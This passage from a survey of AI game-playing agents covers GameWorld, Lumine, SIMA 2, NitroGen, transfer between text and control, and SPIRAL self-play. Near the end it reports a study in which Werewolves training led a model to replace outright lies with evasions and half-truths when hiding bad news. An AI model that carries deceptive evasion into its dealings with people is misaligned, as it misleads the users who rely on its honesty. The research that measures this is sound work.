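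### GameWorld: pixels only, but the clock stops

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu et al., 2026) tested models without that kind of help. The benchmark has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris, Minesweeper, Flappy Bird and a copy of Minecraft. The model sees only screenshots. A separate program reads the score and other variables directly from the game, so grading doesn't depend on another model's reading of the screen.

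Thirteen models played through one or both of two interfaces, making 18 combinations of model and interface. In one interface, the model gave raw mouse and keyboard commands, including exact click coordinates. In the other, it named an action such as "jump" and the harness translated it into key presses. Even the best performed far below humans, and models often made some progress without finishing the task. They were particularly weak at basic timing, finding their way around and coordinating over long stretches. The models date from 2025 and early 2026 and include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

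GameWorld also freezes the game while the model chooses an action. In Flappy Bird, where a bird falls unless the player taps, the bird stays still however long the model takes. The harness then carries out one action, which usually lasts between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, and freezes the game again. This tests whether the model can read the picture and choose a sensible action. When Ouyang and colleagues report that models did comparatively well at "reactive-control" games, they mean that the models made good choices in dangerous moments but didn't have to make them quickly.

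The test also leaves out the main difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, because the prompt explains each game's rules, controls and goal. Mistakes matter less than in ordinary play. If the agent loses its last life, the game restarts within the same step limit, and the agent keeps credit for its best progress so far.

Ouyang and colleagues built a second version, GameWorld-RT, in which the game keeps running while the model reasons. Longer reasoning therefore uses up game time, which it did not do in ARC-AGI-3 or the Portal run. For example, a model that reasons for two seconds may find the right jump after its character has fallen off the platform.

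## 2025–2026: one model trained on gameplay from many games

A harness can pause some games while a large model generates its next action, as in the Portal run, but many games cannot be paused. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that plays for hours while the game keeps running. Its lead author, Weihao Tan, previously led the work on Cradle, which also paused the game for GPT-4o. For Lumine, the developers took a much smaller model and trained it on recordings of people playing.

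### Lumine: five screens and thirty actions a second

Lumine starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had trained on text and images. Five times a second, Lumine receives an image of the screen and writes, as text, a group of six keyboard and mouse actions, each lasting a thirtieth of a second. π0 had earlier used this grouping, called action chunking, to control robots.

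To make a running character jump at a ledge, Lumine could hold the forward key through all six intervals and press the space bar only in the fourth, so the jump starts a tenth of a second into the group. With only one action per screen, it could time the jump only to the nearest fifth of a second.

Agents that operate websites usually specify a point on the screen, and the cursor jumps there and clicks. This doesn't work in most 3D games, where moving the mouse turns the camera, so the movement itself matters. Many website agents also treat a key press as a single event, but in a game, tapping a key can have a different effect from holding it down. Lumine's action format is designed to cover these cases.

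The model has 200 milliseconds to respond before the next screen arrives. A series of optimisations made it 25.3 times faster. Without them, a step that would otherwise take 200 milliseconds would take about five seconds, which is long enough to lose most fights.

Reasoning in words takes even longer. Some earlier agents wrote out their reasoning before every action. *Lumine* calls this inefficient and prone to hallucination (false statements by the model) when control has to be fast. Others used one model to plan and another to carry out the plan, and the two are difficult to train together. Lumine is a single model that either writes its next actions immediately or writes a passage of reasoning first. It could, for example, run along a road for a minute without reasoning, then write a few sentences when the game sets a new objective.

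### Three stages of copying

All the training recordings came from Genshin Impact, an online role-playing game with a large open world, fighting, puzzles and a great many menus and conversations. The developers trained the model in three stages:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,731 hours of human play | Learning basic actions |
| 2 | 200 hours of play matched with instructions | Connecting words with actions |
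| 3 | 15 hours of play with written reasoning | Learning when and how to reason |

The first stage is ordinary behaviour cloning. The model learned to interact with objects, then to use menus and fight at a basic level, and finally to navigate and use game-specific mechanisms. Nobody labelled these skills in the recordings.

After the second stage, Lumine succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes, and it could handle objectives it had not been trained on.

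The third stage used less than 1% of the total hours. This was probably enough because Qwen2-VL could already write sensible text and mainly had to learn to use that ability during play.

The three stages add up to 1,946 hours, about the playing time of two Atari games at 200 million frames each. Lumine learned a far more complicated game quickly by that standard, but it started with what Qwen2-VL had learned from text and images. It also copied people who could already play, while the Atari agents had to discover how to score.

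### A five-hour story, and games Lumine had not seen

The developers tested Lumine on the main story of Mondstadt, the first region of Genshin Impact, and then on material further and further from its training data:

| What Lumine completed | Length | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mondstadt, Act I | About 1 hour | Yes, including the reasoning data |
| Mondstadt, Acts II and III | About 4 hours | Only in the recordings of play |
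| First mission in Liyue, another region | 1 hour | No |
| A mission in Wuthering Waves | 100 minutes | No, a different game |
| First chapter of Honkai: Star Rail | 5 hours | No, a different game |

Lumine was as efficient as expert players in Act I and performed comparably in Acts II and III. The last two rows are zero-shot tests, meaning the developers did no further training on either game. Gato, by contrast, needed fine-tuning even to learn a new way of stacking the same blocks.

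However, Honkai: Star Rail and Wuthering Waves closely resemble Genshin Impact, the game Lumine trained on. miHoYo made both Honkai: Star Rail and Genshin Impact, and Wuthering Waves is an open-world role-playing game in a similar style. In all three, the player controls an animated character seen from behind, talks to other characters by choosing lines from a list, and follows markers to the next objective. A person who had played Genshin Impact for hundreds of hours would also find the other two easy to pick up.

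The objection is stronger for Wuthering Waves than for Star Rail. Fights in Star Rail are turn-based, and the player chooses attacks from a short menu, so Lumine could not just reuse the dodging and timing it had learned. It had to read what the options did. Pretraining may have helped here, either because it enabled Lumine to interpret the descriptions or because it included text about the game, which came out in 2023. Lumine's success is therefore good evidence that skills transfer within a family of games, but weak evidence about strategy games or puzzles without instructions.

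Story games also require less planning because the game announces the next objective, marks it on the map and usually lets the player try again after a defeat. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, doesn't tell the player the goal. A five-hour story is a hard test of whether an agent can keep acting sensibly, but it doesn't require the agent to plan five hours ahead.

*Lumine* compares agents by how long a person would need for the longest task each can complete. This was 10 seconds for SIMA, 45 minutes for OpenAI Five, an hour for Cradle and five hours for Lumine. Language models had already finished Pokémon games that take people much longer, but those games don't require the player to act in real time. *Lumine* claims to be first only for missions that take several hours in real time.

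### Four seconds of pictures

Lumine keeps up to 20 recent steps in its context window, which covers four seconds at five steps a second. It retains older information only if it wrote that information down in a passage of reasoning, because those passages stay in the context as long-term memory. If it runs past a treasure chest while fighting and writes nothing about it, it has no record of the chest five seconds later.

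This arrangement also lets written mistakes persist. If Lumine writes that it has already spoken to a character when it hasn't, the screen that could have corrected it soon disappears, but the false sentence remains and affects later decisions. In one case, Lumine lost about two hours after a hallucination.

### SIMA 2: teaching Gemini to act

DeepMind announced SIMA 2 on November 13, 2025, the same date that appears on the Lumine paper. Unlike the first SIMA, it is a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general language model, further trained to play games.

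*SIMA 2*'s developers trained it on recordings of people playing games, with descriptions written partly by people and partly by Gemini. The descriptions link events on the screen to language about goals and plans, so the model can generate text that describes its plan and explains its steps to the user. Users can also give it instructions that combine words with pictures.

According to the technical report's abstract, *SIMA 2* substantially closes the gap between its predecessor and human players across a range of games. It also did better than the first SIMA in games held back from training, such as the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. Valheim, one of the first SIMA's games, is also about Viking survival, so it is unclear how much ASKA differs from earlier games, as with Lumine's new games. As an example of transfer, DeepMind says SIMA 2 applies what it has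 learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another.

Training a language model to act can damage its other abilities, as it did in the smaller PaLM-E models. SIMA 2's developers guarded against this by mixing gameplay with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, much as RT-2's developers kept web data in their training mixture. *SIMA 2* reports that the model retains the core reasoning abilities of its base model. The paper does not claim that nothing was lost, but this result makes SIMA 2 a much better example than Lumine of one set of weights that can both play and hold a conversation.

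SIMA 2 can also practise a new game without recordings of people playing it. Gemini proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and Gemini gives the attempt an estimated score. The recorded attempts and their scores then help to train the next version of the agent. RoboCat had practised in a similar way on real robots, but people had to demonstrate each new task first.

The weak point of such a loop is the judge. Suppose it approves 90% of successful attempts but also 10% of failures, and the next version copies every attempt it approves:

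| Agent's success rate | Approved successes per 100 attempts | Approved failures per 100 attempts | Share of approved attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 60% | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The same judge is therefore much more useful to an agent that already has some skill. If the agent succeeded 5% of the time, most of the attempts the next version copied would be failures. These figures are invented, but they suggest why an agent should first learn general skills from human recordings and the tasks Gemini proposes should not be too difficult.

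DeepMind says *SIMA 2* still has trouble with very long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, and with precise keyboard and mouse control. It also lists the model's short memory as a weakness, which remains because a longer context window would slow its responses. Lumine was limited to four seconds of pictures for the same reason.

### Where the gameplay comes from

Text for training language models and video of games both exist in enormous quantities, but most of the video doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. Developers have found several ways to get recordings that include the button presses.

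*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, represents all actions as key presses and mouse movements. These work in almost any computer game, whereas a command such as "craft a pickaxe" works only in games that have pickaxes and software to carry out the command. The shared format let the developers combine recordings of many games, recordings of agents using other software, and ordinary images and text into a training set of more than 500 billion tokens. Gato was trained on a similar number of tokens but started from random weights, while Game-TARS started from an already trained model.

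Recorded play is very repetitive, so a model can easily learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the screen. If a player holds the forward key for 15 steps and then turns left, a model that always repeats the previous action would be right at nearly every step but would never turn. This is a form of causal confusion, in which the model treats the previous action as the cause of the next one. Game-TARS reduces the problem by giving an action less weight in the training loss the longer it continues.

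In a hypothetical version of this rule, the weight halves with each repetition. The 15 forward steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to almost 2, and the turn has a weight of 1. The turn's share of the total rises from one sixteenth to about one third, so training puts much more emphasis on learning what on the screen made the player turn.

*Game-TARS* reports that its model achieved twice the best previous success rate on Minecraft tasks and came close to human performance in web games it had not trained on. The model also did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooting games. Those models were much stronger at general reasoning, but shooting games depend mainly on aiming and reacting, which only Game-TARS had been trained to do. Like Lumine, Game-TARS reasons only at some steps.

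NitroGen was trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video. Some people who post such videos show a small picture of their controller on the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. NitroGen's developers found suitable videos and trained a separate network to identify the actions in each frame from these pictures. If the A button lights up as the character jumps, for example, the video becomes a training example that connects the screen with pressing A. The developers didn't need to hire anyone to play or get the players' cooperation.

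The trained *NitroGen* model has 493 million weights, less than half as many as Gato. It takes in images and produces gamepad actions using a method related to π0's. It has no text output, so it cannot explain what it is doing or discuss other subjects. According to its model card, it works best with games designed for a gamepad, such as platform and racing games, and less well with strategy games that rely on a mouse and keyboard. Its training videos cover far more games than Gato's data did, but it does fewer kinds of tasks than Gato.

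The best evidence of *NitroGen*'s generality comes from games that were not in its training data. After fine-tuning on these games, it succeeded up to 52% more often than a model trained from scratch. This increase is relative, so if the model trained from scratch succeeded 40% of the time, NitroGen would succeed about 61% of the time. The typical gain was smaller, since 52% was the largest reported. Still, a clear benefit from training on many games is progress, because Gato's training on other Atari games had made it worse at learning Boxing.

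Game companies have also begun to train such agents. In October 2026, researchers from miHoYo and several universities released GameScaling, a family of open models that play with a keyboard and mouse, as TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026) reports. Unlike other developers of these agents, a publisher can in principle record players' inputs directly inside its own games, without hiring players or reading the inputs from pictures of buttons in videos.

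*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) automates the supply of games as well as the training. A coding agent can write a small game and use its rules to write a program that plays it well. That program can read the exact position of every object from the game's memory, while the model trained on its play has to work from the picture. Gato had learned BabyAI from a hand-written program with the same kind of advantage. Such data are cheap to produce and correctly labelled, and the developer can generate more games that exercise a skill the model lacks. However, the games may all be simple in similar ways, so a model could do well in them and still fail in a commercial game that took people years to make.

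### Lumine 2: 134 games in one model

*Lumine 2* (2026), published in early December, extends the first Lumine's method from one game to 134. Tan again led the team, which trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of play and released its weights, training method and recordings. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, writes that the released recordings total 8,788 hours and that training used 256 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

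The projects differ greatly in how they divide their data between breadth and depth:

| System | Training games | Hours of play | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumine | 1 | 1,946 | 1,946 hours |
| Lumine 2 | 134 | More than 10,000 | About 75 hours |
| NitroGen | More than 1,000 | 40,000 | About 40 hours |

*Lumine 2* finished the main story of the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. Its developers believe it was the first agent to complete the entire main story of a modern big-budget game. It played in real time with the keyboard and mouse and received only the screen as input, without the position data that GPT-6 Astra had in Portal.

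At five steps a second, the Cyberpunk run contains about 427,000 steps. If one step in 10,000 had caused a failure that ended the run, Lumine 2 would have faced about 43 such failures. So it must have been able to recover from its mistakes, helped by the game, which restores the player to an earlier point after a death. Models trained by behaviour cloning normally recover poorly from mistakes, but more varied recordings should help, because players of 134 games make and correct many different mistakes.

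Faisal compares the 23.7 hours with an average of about 27.3 for human players. People spend some of that time looking at the scenery, reading messages and taking on side jobs, so the shorter time doesn't make Lumine 2 a better player than the average human. The published material also doesn't include how often Lumine 2 had to retry a mission or how often it failed in each game.

Comparing the two Lumines also requires care. The new agent took 14.3 hours to complete the Mondstadt story, which normally takes about five. But it started from a fresh account, and Genshin Impact normally unlocks later acts only after the player reaches a certain rank, so much of the extra time may have gone into raising the account's rank.

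### How Lumine 2 remembers

The new model builds on Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent model from Alibaba. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) gives further details from the model's documentation. Lumine 2 remembers on two timescales:

- Its recent history holds up to 120 screens, or 24 seconds, six times as long as the first Lumine's.
- Its episodic history holds 15 earlier passages of reasoning, which usually go back several minutes.

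The second memory reaches further back when the model reasons less often. If the model writes a passage every 20 seconds, 15 passages cover five minutes. If a difficult fight makes it reason every four seconds, they cover only one minute. A busy period can therefore push out a note that the agent will need later.

Lumine 2's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and each screen takes up about 1,000 of them, nearly as many as Gato's entire window held. A longer context requires more computation because every layer of a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, only 8 of the 32 layers do this. The other 24 keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation they need for each new token stays the same however long the game has lasted.

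The program also has to discard old material without slowing down. The developers call their method Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid. A sliding window drops its oldest item each time a new one arrives. A sawtooth window fills up and is then cut back all at once, so a graph of its length looks like the edge of a saw. Making fewer cuts can save computation, because a transformer normally stores its calculations for earlier tokens, and removing a token may make the stored results for later ones unusable. The hybrid method lets a session continue indefinitely with the model still responding in time.

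According to Local Model Watch, a step takes 136 milliseconds on average, which leaves 64 milliseconds before the next screen. The model and the game run on one RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for home computers. The largest RT-2 was slower and needed a data centre.

### New stories and new games

Lumine 2 trained on an average of 75 hours of recordings per game, which may have covered the Cyberpunk 2077 story several times. It also completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of the game. This result is more informative because the recordings contained nothing from the expansion, so *Lumine 2* could not have learned the route through those missions from them. The controls, menus and weapons were already familiar, making this a test of new missions in a known game, like the first Lumine's visit to Liyue.

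The developers evaluated the agent in 35 games, 14 of which were not in the training data. The unseen games include Honkai: Star Rail and the martial-arts game Phantom Blade Zero. The developers report hours of meaningful progress, which is encouraging but imprecise, because three hours could be most of a short game or a small part of a long one. In *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, Kaneko (2026) notes that performance varied from game to game and that the agent can be rather clumsy.

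Local Model Watch adds that the model receives a separate system prompt for each game, along with an instruction describing the task. A prompt that only listed the controls would help the model about as much as a manual, but one that explained how to beat the game's enemies would contain some of the solution, as did the harness the Duke researchers built for ARC-AGI-3. Zero-shot results are therefore easiest to interpret alongside the prompt used.

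Lumine 2 reasons in words but is not a general conversational model. Its documentation gives no scores on tasks other than games, so it is unclear how much of Qwen3.5's ability with text it kept after training. It often reasons in Chinese even when the game is in English, and the developers offer a less thoroughly tested version that uses more English. Because it operates the computer's real keyboard and mouse, its actions can also affect other programs. The developers advise running it under supervision on a separate or virtual machine.

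*Lumine 2* reports that moving and aiming are no longer the main obstacle, and attributes the recurring failures to memory and in-context learning, the ability to learn from the context window without changing the weights. A difficult boss fight depends on both. A person who loses ten times learns which movement comes before each attack and when to dodge. After a three-minute attempt, Lumine 2 starts the next one with no images from the beginning of the last. It can use what it wrote down, but only if it noticed the right thing and 15 newer passages have not replaced the note. Otherwise it starts the eleventh attempt knowing about as much as it did at the first.

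## Whether learning text helps acting, and learning to act helps text

Lumine 2 started from a model of text and images, and SIMA 2 kept Gemini's core reasoning abilities after it learned to play. Neither fact shows that one skill improved the other, since a network can learn both without either affecting the other. To detect transfer, researchers have to compare networks that differ only in whether they were also trained on the other skill.

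### Wikipedia before walking robots

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tested whether learning text helps a model with control tasks that involve no words. They trained a network to predict Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task with the Decision Transformer method. The tasks included making simulated robots walk and playing four Atari games.

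One of their networks, ChibiT, was the same size as the original Decision Transformer and learned from about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also tried a small GPT-2 and an image model, ImageGPT, that had learned to predict pictures pixel by pixel.

| Earlier training | Average score on nine robot datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia (ChibiT) | 78.3 |
| Web text (GPT-2) | 80.1 |
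| Pictures (ImageGPT) | 3.7 |

Learning text first also shortened training. On one walking task, ChibiT came close to its best score after 43 minutes, while the ordinary Decision Transformer took 3 hours and 14 minutes. The gains on Atari were small. In Breakout, for example, ChibiT scored 280 and the Decision Transformer 268, but ChibiT's runs varied by about 64 points either way.

Reid and colleagues suggested that language and recorded play have an underlying similarity because both are naturally sequences, unlike pictures. They expected everyone to eventually start from a language model for this kind of task. But they copied the score of 74.7 from the original Decision Transformer paper and ran their own networks only three times per task, so a difference of four or five points needed checking.

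Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, examined the networks' weights and found that they changed little during fine-tuning. The results support the idea that text gives a network something like context, which it then uses in the control task. They also suggest that ImageGPT failed because its gradients were large and the training program cuts large gradients down to a fixed limit, which may have stopped it from learning properly.

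*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more decisive test, which replaced Wikipedia with nonsense. A program made up an alphabet of 100 tokens and gave each one a random set of probabilities for the token that follows it. The network learned to predict long sequences of these tokens, which have no grammar, no meaning and no memory beyond the previous token. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 12 robot datasets, with 20 runs on each:

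| Earlier training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random sequences | 73.6 |

The nonsense worked better than Wikipedia and needed a quarter as many training updates. Sequences in which each token was independent of the others also beat Wikipedia. Making each token depend on the previous five, which is a little more like language, lowered the average to 71.8. A similar treatment also helped CQL, which uses a simpler network than a transformer.

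So the benefit in these tasks didn't come from anything ChibiT had learned about language. A more likely explanation is that training on almost any prediction task moves the weights from their random starting values to values from which further training works better. The result also weakens Takagi's account, because independent tokens contain no context to learn from.

Text can still help with acting. RT-2 could follow an instruction to move a can to the person with glasses, and training on random tokens would not have taught it what glasses are. Knowledge from text seems to help when the task refers to things people write about, but a walking robot that receives only joint angles has no use for it.

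### JAT, which had no version without text

JAT, the open model based on Gato, learned text and control at the same time. Gallouédec and colleagues gave it one table of vectors for both words and numbered actions, and one output layer for choosing both words in a sentence and button presses in Atari. They also sampled three of the text and captioning datasets ten times as often as the other tasks. If learning text and learning to play help each other, these shared layers would be a good place to look for the effect.

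After training, JAT did better than the average human in 21 of 57 Atari games. But the main experiments don't include a JAT trained without text, so they can't show how text affected that number, if at all. Gallouédec and colleagues suspected transfer among the BabyAI tasks, where JAT reached 90% of the expert score after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps, though they say they have no proof. Those tasks all take place in similar grid worlds, so this would be transfer between closely related tasks.

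They also wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work showing transfer across domains in such agents. PaLM-E had gained from training on mixed data, but it only wrote plans, so it was not an agent of this kind. In Gato's tests on four held-out tasks, earlier training on only text and images had helped with just one.

### A formula for competition and synergy

Whether two kinds of data help each other may depend on the size of the network. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), using more than 250 training runs and seven kinds of data: text, code, images, speech, molecules written as strings of symbols, images with captions, and speech with transcripts.

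For a single modality, they used a formula from earlier work on language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a network and too little data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

For two modalities in equal amounts, they started from the average of the two separate losses and added an interaction:

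L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The constants C, A, B, α and β in the new part are specific to each pair of modalities. C is the most that the two modalities can help each other, for example because a transcript and a recording contain some of the same information. The last two terms measure how much sharing a network hurts them. If C is larger than the sum of these terms, the joint network does better than two separate ones, which the paper calls synergy. If C is smaller, the modalities compete. The competition barrier is the point where C equals the sum.

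Suppose that C is 0.10, that the size term is 0.12 for a network of a billion weights, and that the data term is 0.03. The interaction is −0.10 + 0.12 + 0.03 = +0.05, so sharing raises the loss. If α is 0.3, making the network ten times as large halves the size term to 0.06. The interaction becomes −0.01, so the two modalities help each other slightly.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the formula to networks of up to 6.7 billion weights and predicted that speech and text would cross the barrier with the least compute at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network of 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. The comparison was demanding because each separate network was as large as the joint one, so a joint network at the barrier already matches two networks of its own size.

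The competition also appeared during training. In one run of a network with 2.7 billion weights, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps while the overall loss kept falling. Such pauses were rarer in larger networks.

This fits Reed and colleagues' suspicion that Gato was too small to play Atari as well as a network trained only on Atari. With more weights, the competition might have faded. But none of the seven modalities includes actions or gameplay, so the study gives no value of C for text and Atari. If that value is close to zero, using a larger network would stop the two from harming each other, but training on both still wouldn't improve either one.

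The formula also describes each pair's average loss with a single interaction term, so it could hide a case where text helps acting but acting harms text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the formula also simplifies by keeping C constant at every scale. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes a more flexible version that has a separate coefficient for each direction and allows for unequal amounts of data and repeated data.

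### Learning from results that a program can check

Experiments on whether learning to act helps with text mostly use reinforcement learning, which suits language models when a program can check the result. For example, a model can be rewarded when its answer to a mathematical problem matches the known one, or when its repair to a piece of software makes the project's tests pass. Developers now train general models on many such tasks, each with its own tools and checking program. A game can be another of these tasks because its rules determine who has won.

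Researchers cannot tell from a finished commercial model what any one environment contributed, because its training mixed them all. Training a small model on a few games and testing it on something else is more useful for this.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker. The same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. It received no reward until the game ended, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

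The two sides of a game don't always have equal chances, so the program keeps a running average b of the results for each side of each game:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R  and  advantage = R − b

Here R is the result of the latest game, and the advantage determines how strongly training reinforces everything the model wrote in that game. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win, scored as 1, then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, because winning is harder when moving second. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages for each player, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves. Its score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

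The trained models were tested on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics, one in science and one covering many subjects. One control group learned by copying 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
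| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from tic-tac-toe, poker and haggling is remarkable, but only the first three models made large gains. These are base models, which had learned to predict text but had little or no training in following instructions. The last two models had already had such training, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

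### Better reasoning or better form?

A base model's score often understates its ability, because the model may ramble or fail to put its answer where the marking program reads it. Practice at writing some reasoning followed by one clear answer could raise the score without making the model better at mathematics.

The game results suggest that this was part of the explanation. Before self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that chose random moves won 24.5%. A model that does worse than random play is probably making a lot of invalid moves. Self-play raised the base model's win rate to 54.3%, but the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 52.7% without this training.

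Another control suggests that form is not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained the base model at poker against a fixed opponent, a small version of Gemini. It went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, so it must have learned to write valid moves. Yet its average on the eight tests fell slightly, to 33.4, while self-play at the same game raised the base model's average to 43.4.

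However, the results behind the average differed by test. Training against the fixed opponent still raised the score on the many-subject test from 47.2 to 55.5, most of the way to the 57.7 reached through self-play. On one of the mathematics contests, it lowered the score from 42.4 to 29.8, while self-play raised it to 61.2. Form could therefore explain much of the gain in general knowledge, but it is unlikely to explain the gain in mathematics.

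Longer reasoning is a less likely cause. During successful training, the model's responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters while its scores rose. There is no sign here that training on games made the model write more, although its answers on the mathematics tests could still have been longer.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. According to its labels, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values, which is natural in poker, in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The same habits therefore occur in both games and mathematics, but they may not have come from the games, since the model was trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played.

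Training on more games brought little or no further gain. The 4-billion-weight model scored 43.4 on the eight tests after training on poker alone, 44.5 after all three games, and only 41.3 after tic-tac-toe and poker. Liu and colleagues also mention ViGaL, a 2025 project in which a model practised visual games by itself and then did better at mathematics without any mathematical training. There too, some or all of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format, and a comparison with a model that had already learned the format would help to settle the question.

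### Werewolves and other liars

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used games played mostly by talking. In Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. Each day, all the surviving players talk and then vote to execute a suspect. The study trained models on Werewolves and two other games with hidden roles, Undercover and Insider, and held back three more: Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon.

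Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, was first trained to copy the winners' turns from 292 games played by stronger models, then trained by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, it played one seat, frozen copies of itself played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, played the other team. The model played each set of roles eight times, and the program compared the eight results.

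If the model won two of the eight, each win received an advantage of +1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it won all eight or none, the results were all the same, so the model learned nothing from that deal. The rules determined who had won, so the researchers didn't need another model to judge the conversation.

| Qwen3-4B against Gemma-3-27B | Three trained games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
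| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After copying winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The strategy guide is a useful control because it tests whether the model only lacked advice. Copying, another control, made the model more coherent and greatly improved its results in the games it had copied, but had no measurable effect on its results in new games.

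The reported 54.4% win rate in new games is somewhat inflated because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the saved version of the model that did best on those same games. When they repeated the training, the win rate in new games reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, about the same as the untrained model's. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method, each tested at a fixed point, averaged 45.8%, and all ten did better than the copying model. A gain of about six percentage points over copying is therefore a safer estimate than fifteen.

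The main run also shows that scores on training games can be misleading. Between 180 and 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the trained games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the new games. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word and can still win by guessing it after being caught. The model's rate of correct guesses fell from 92% to 37%, and it began to say things like "I need to eat some cheese". Anyone who trains a model in many environments needs to hold some back to detect this kind of decline, and ideally a further set for choosing when to stop.

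In new games, the model's win rate improved during reinforcement learning even though invalid actions rose from 0.6% to 5.9%, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. The model seems to have learned to cooperate. When it had to find the hidden players, it called for votes on named suspects in 32% of its speeches, up from 8%, and it voted for a hidden player more often, even in new games. These skills also worked against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played before. But when it played the hidden side against Qwen, it won 37.5% of games both before and after reinforcement learning, so it had probably learned to fool Gemma in particular.

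*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reaches the less optimistic conclusion that rewarding only the final win or loss does not reliably teach this kind of game. A vote can go wrong for reasons unrelated to what one player said, so the result is a noisy measure of how well that player played. Adding rewards for reading other players correctly and for influencing them worked better. The uneven results that He and colleagues found in new games are compatible with this.

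The study's only test outside games measured lying. In AI-LieDar, a model talks to people in situations where it has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 62% of conversations in the untrained model to 47% after copying and 31% after the longest training. But between the last two stages, evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. The model had carried over a habit from the games, where making an accusation nobody can disprove is safer than telling a lie that others can expose. Learning to act therefore affected how the model used text, but didn't make it more honest. The study didn't test mathematics, writing or general knowledge.

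### What a competent agent must know about its world

Language models learn to predict, while most of the agents in earlier sections learned only which action to take. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve enough goals that take many steps, its choices contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if no one trained it to predict.

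The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent receives a goal made up of at most n steps, and it always achieves such goals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Someone who can only watch what the agent chooses can then work out an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

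|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works 70% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps. If it can handle goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02.

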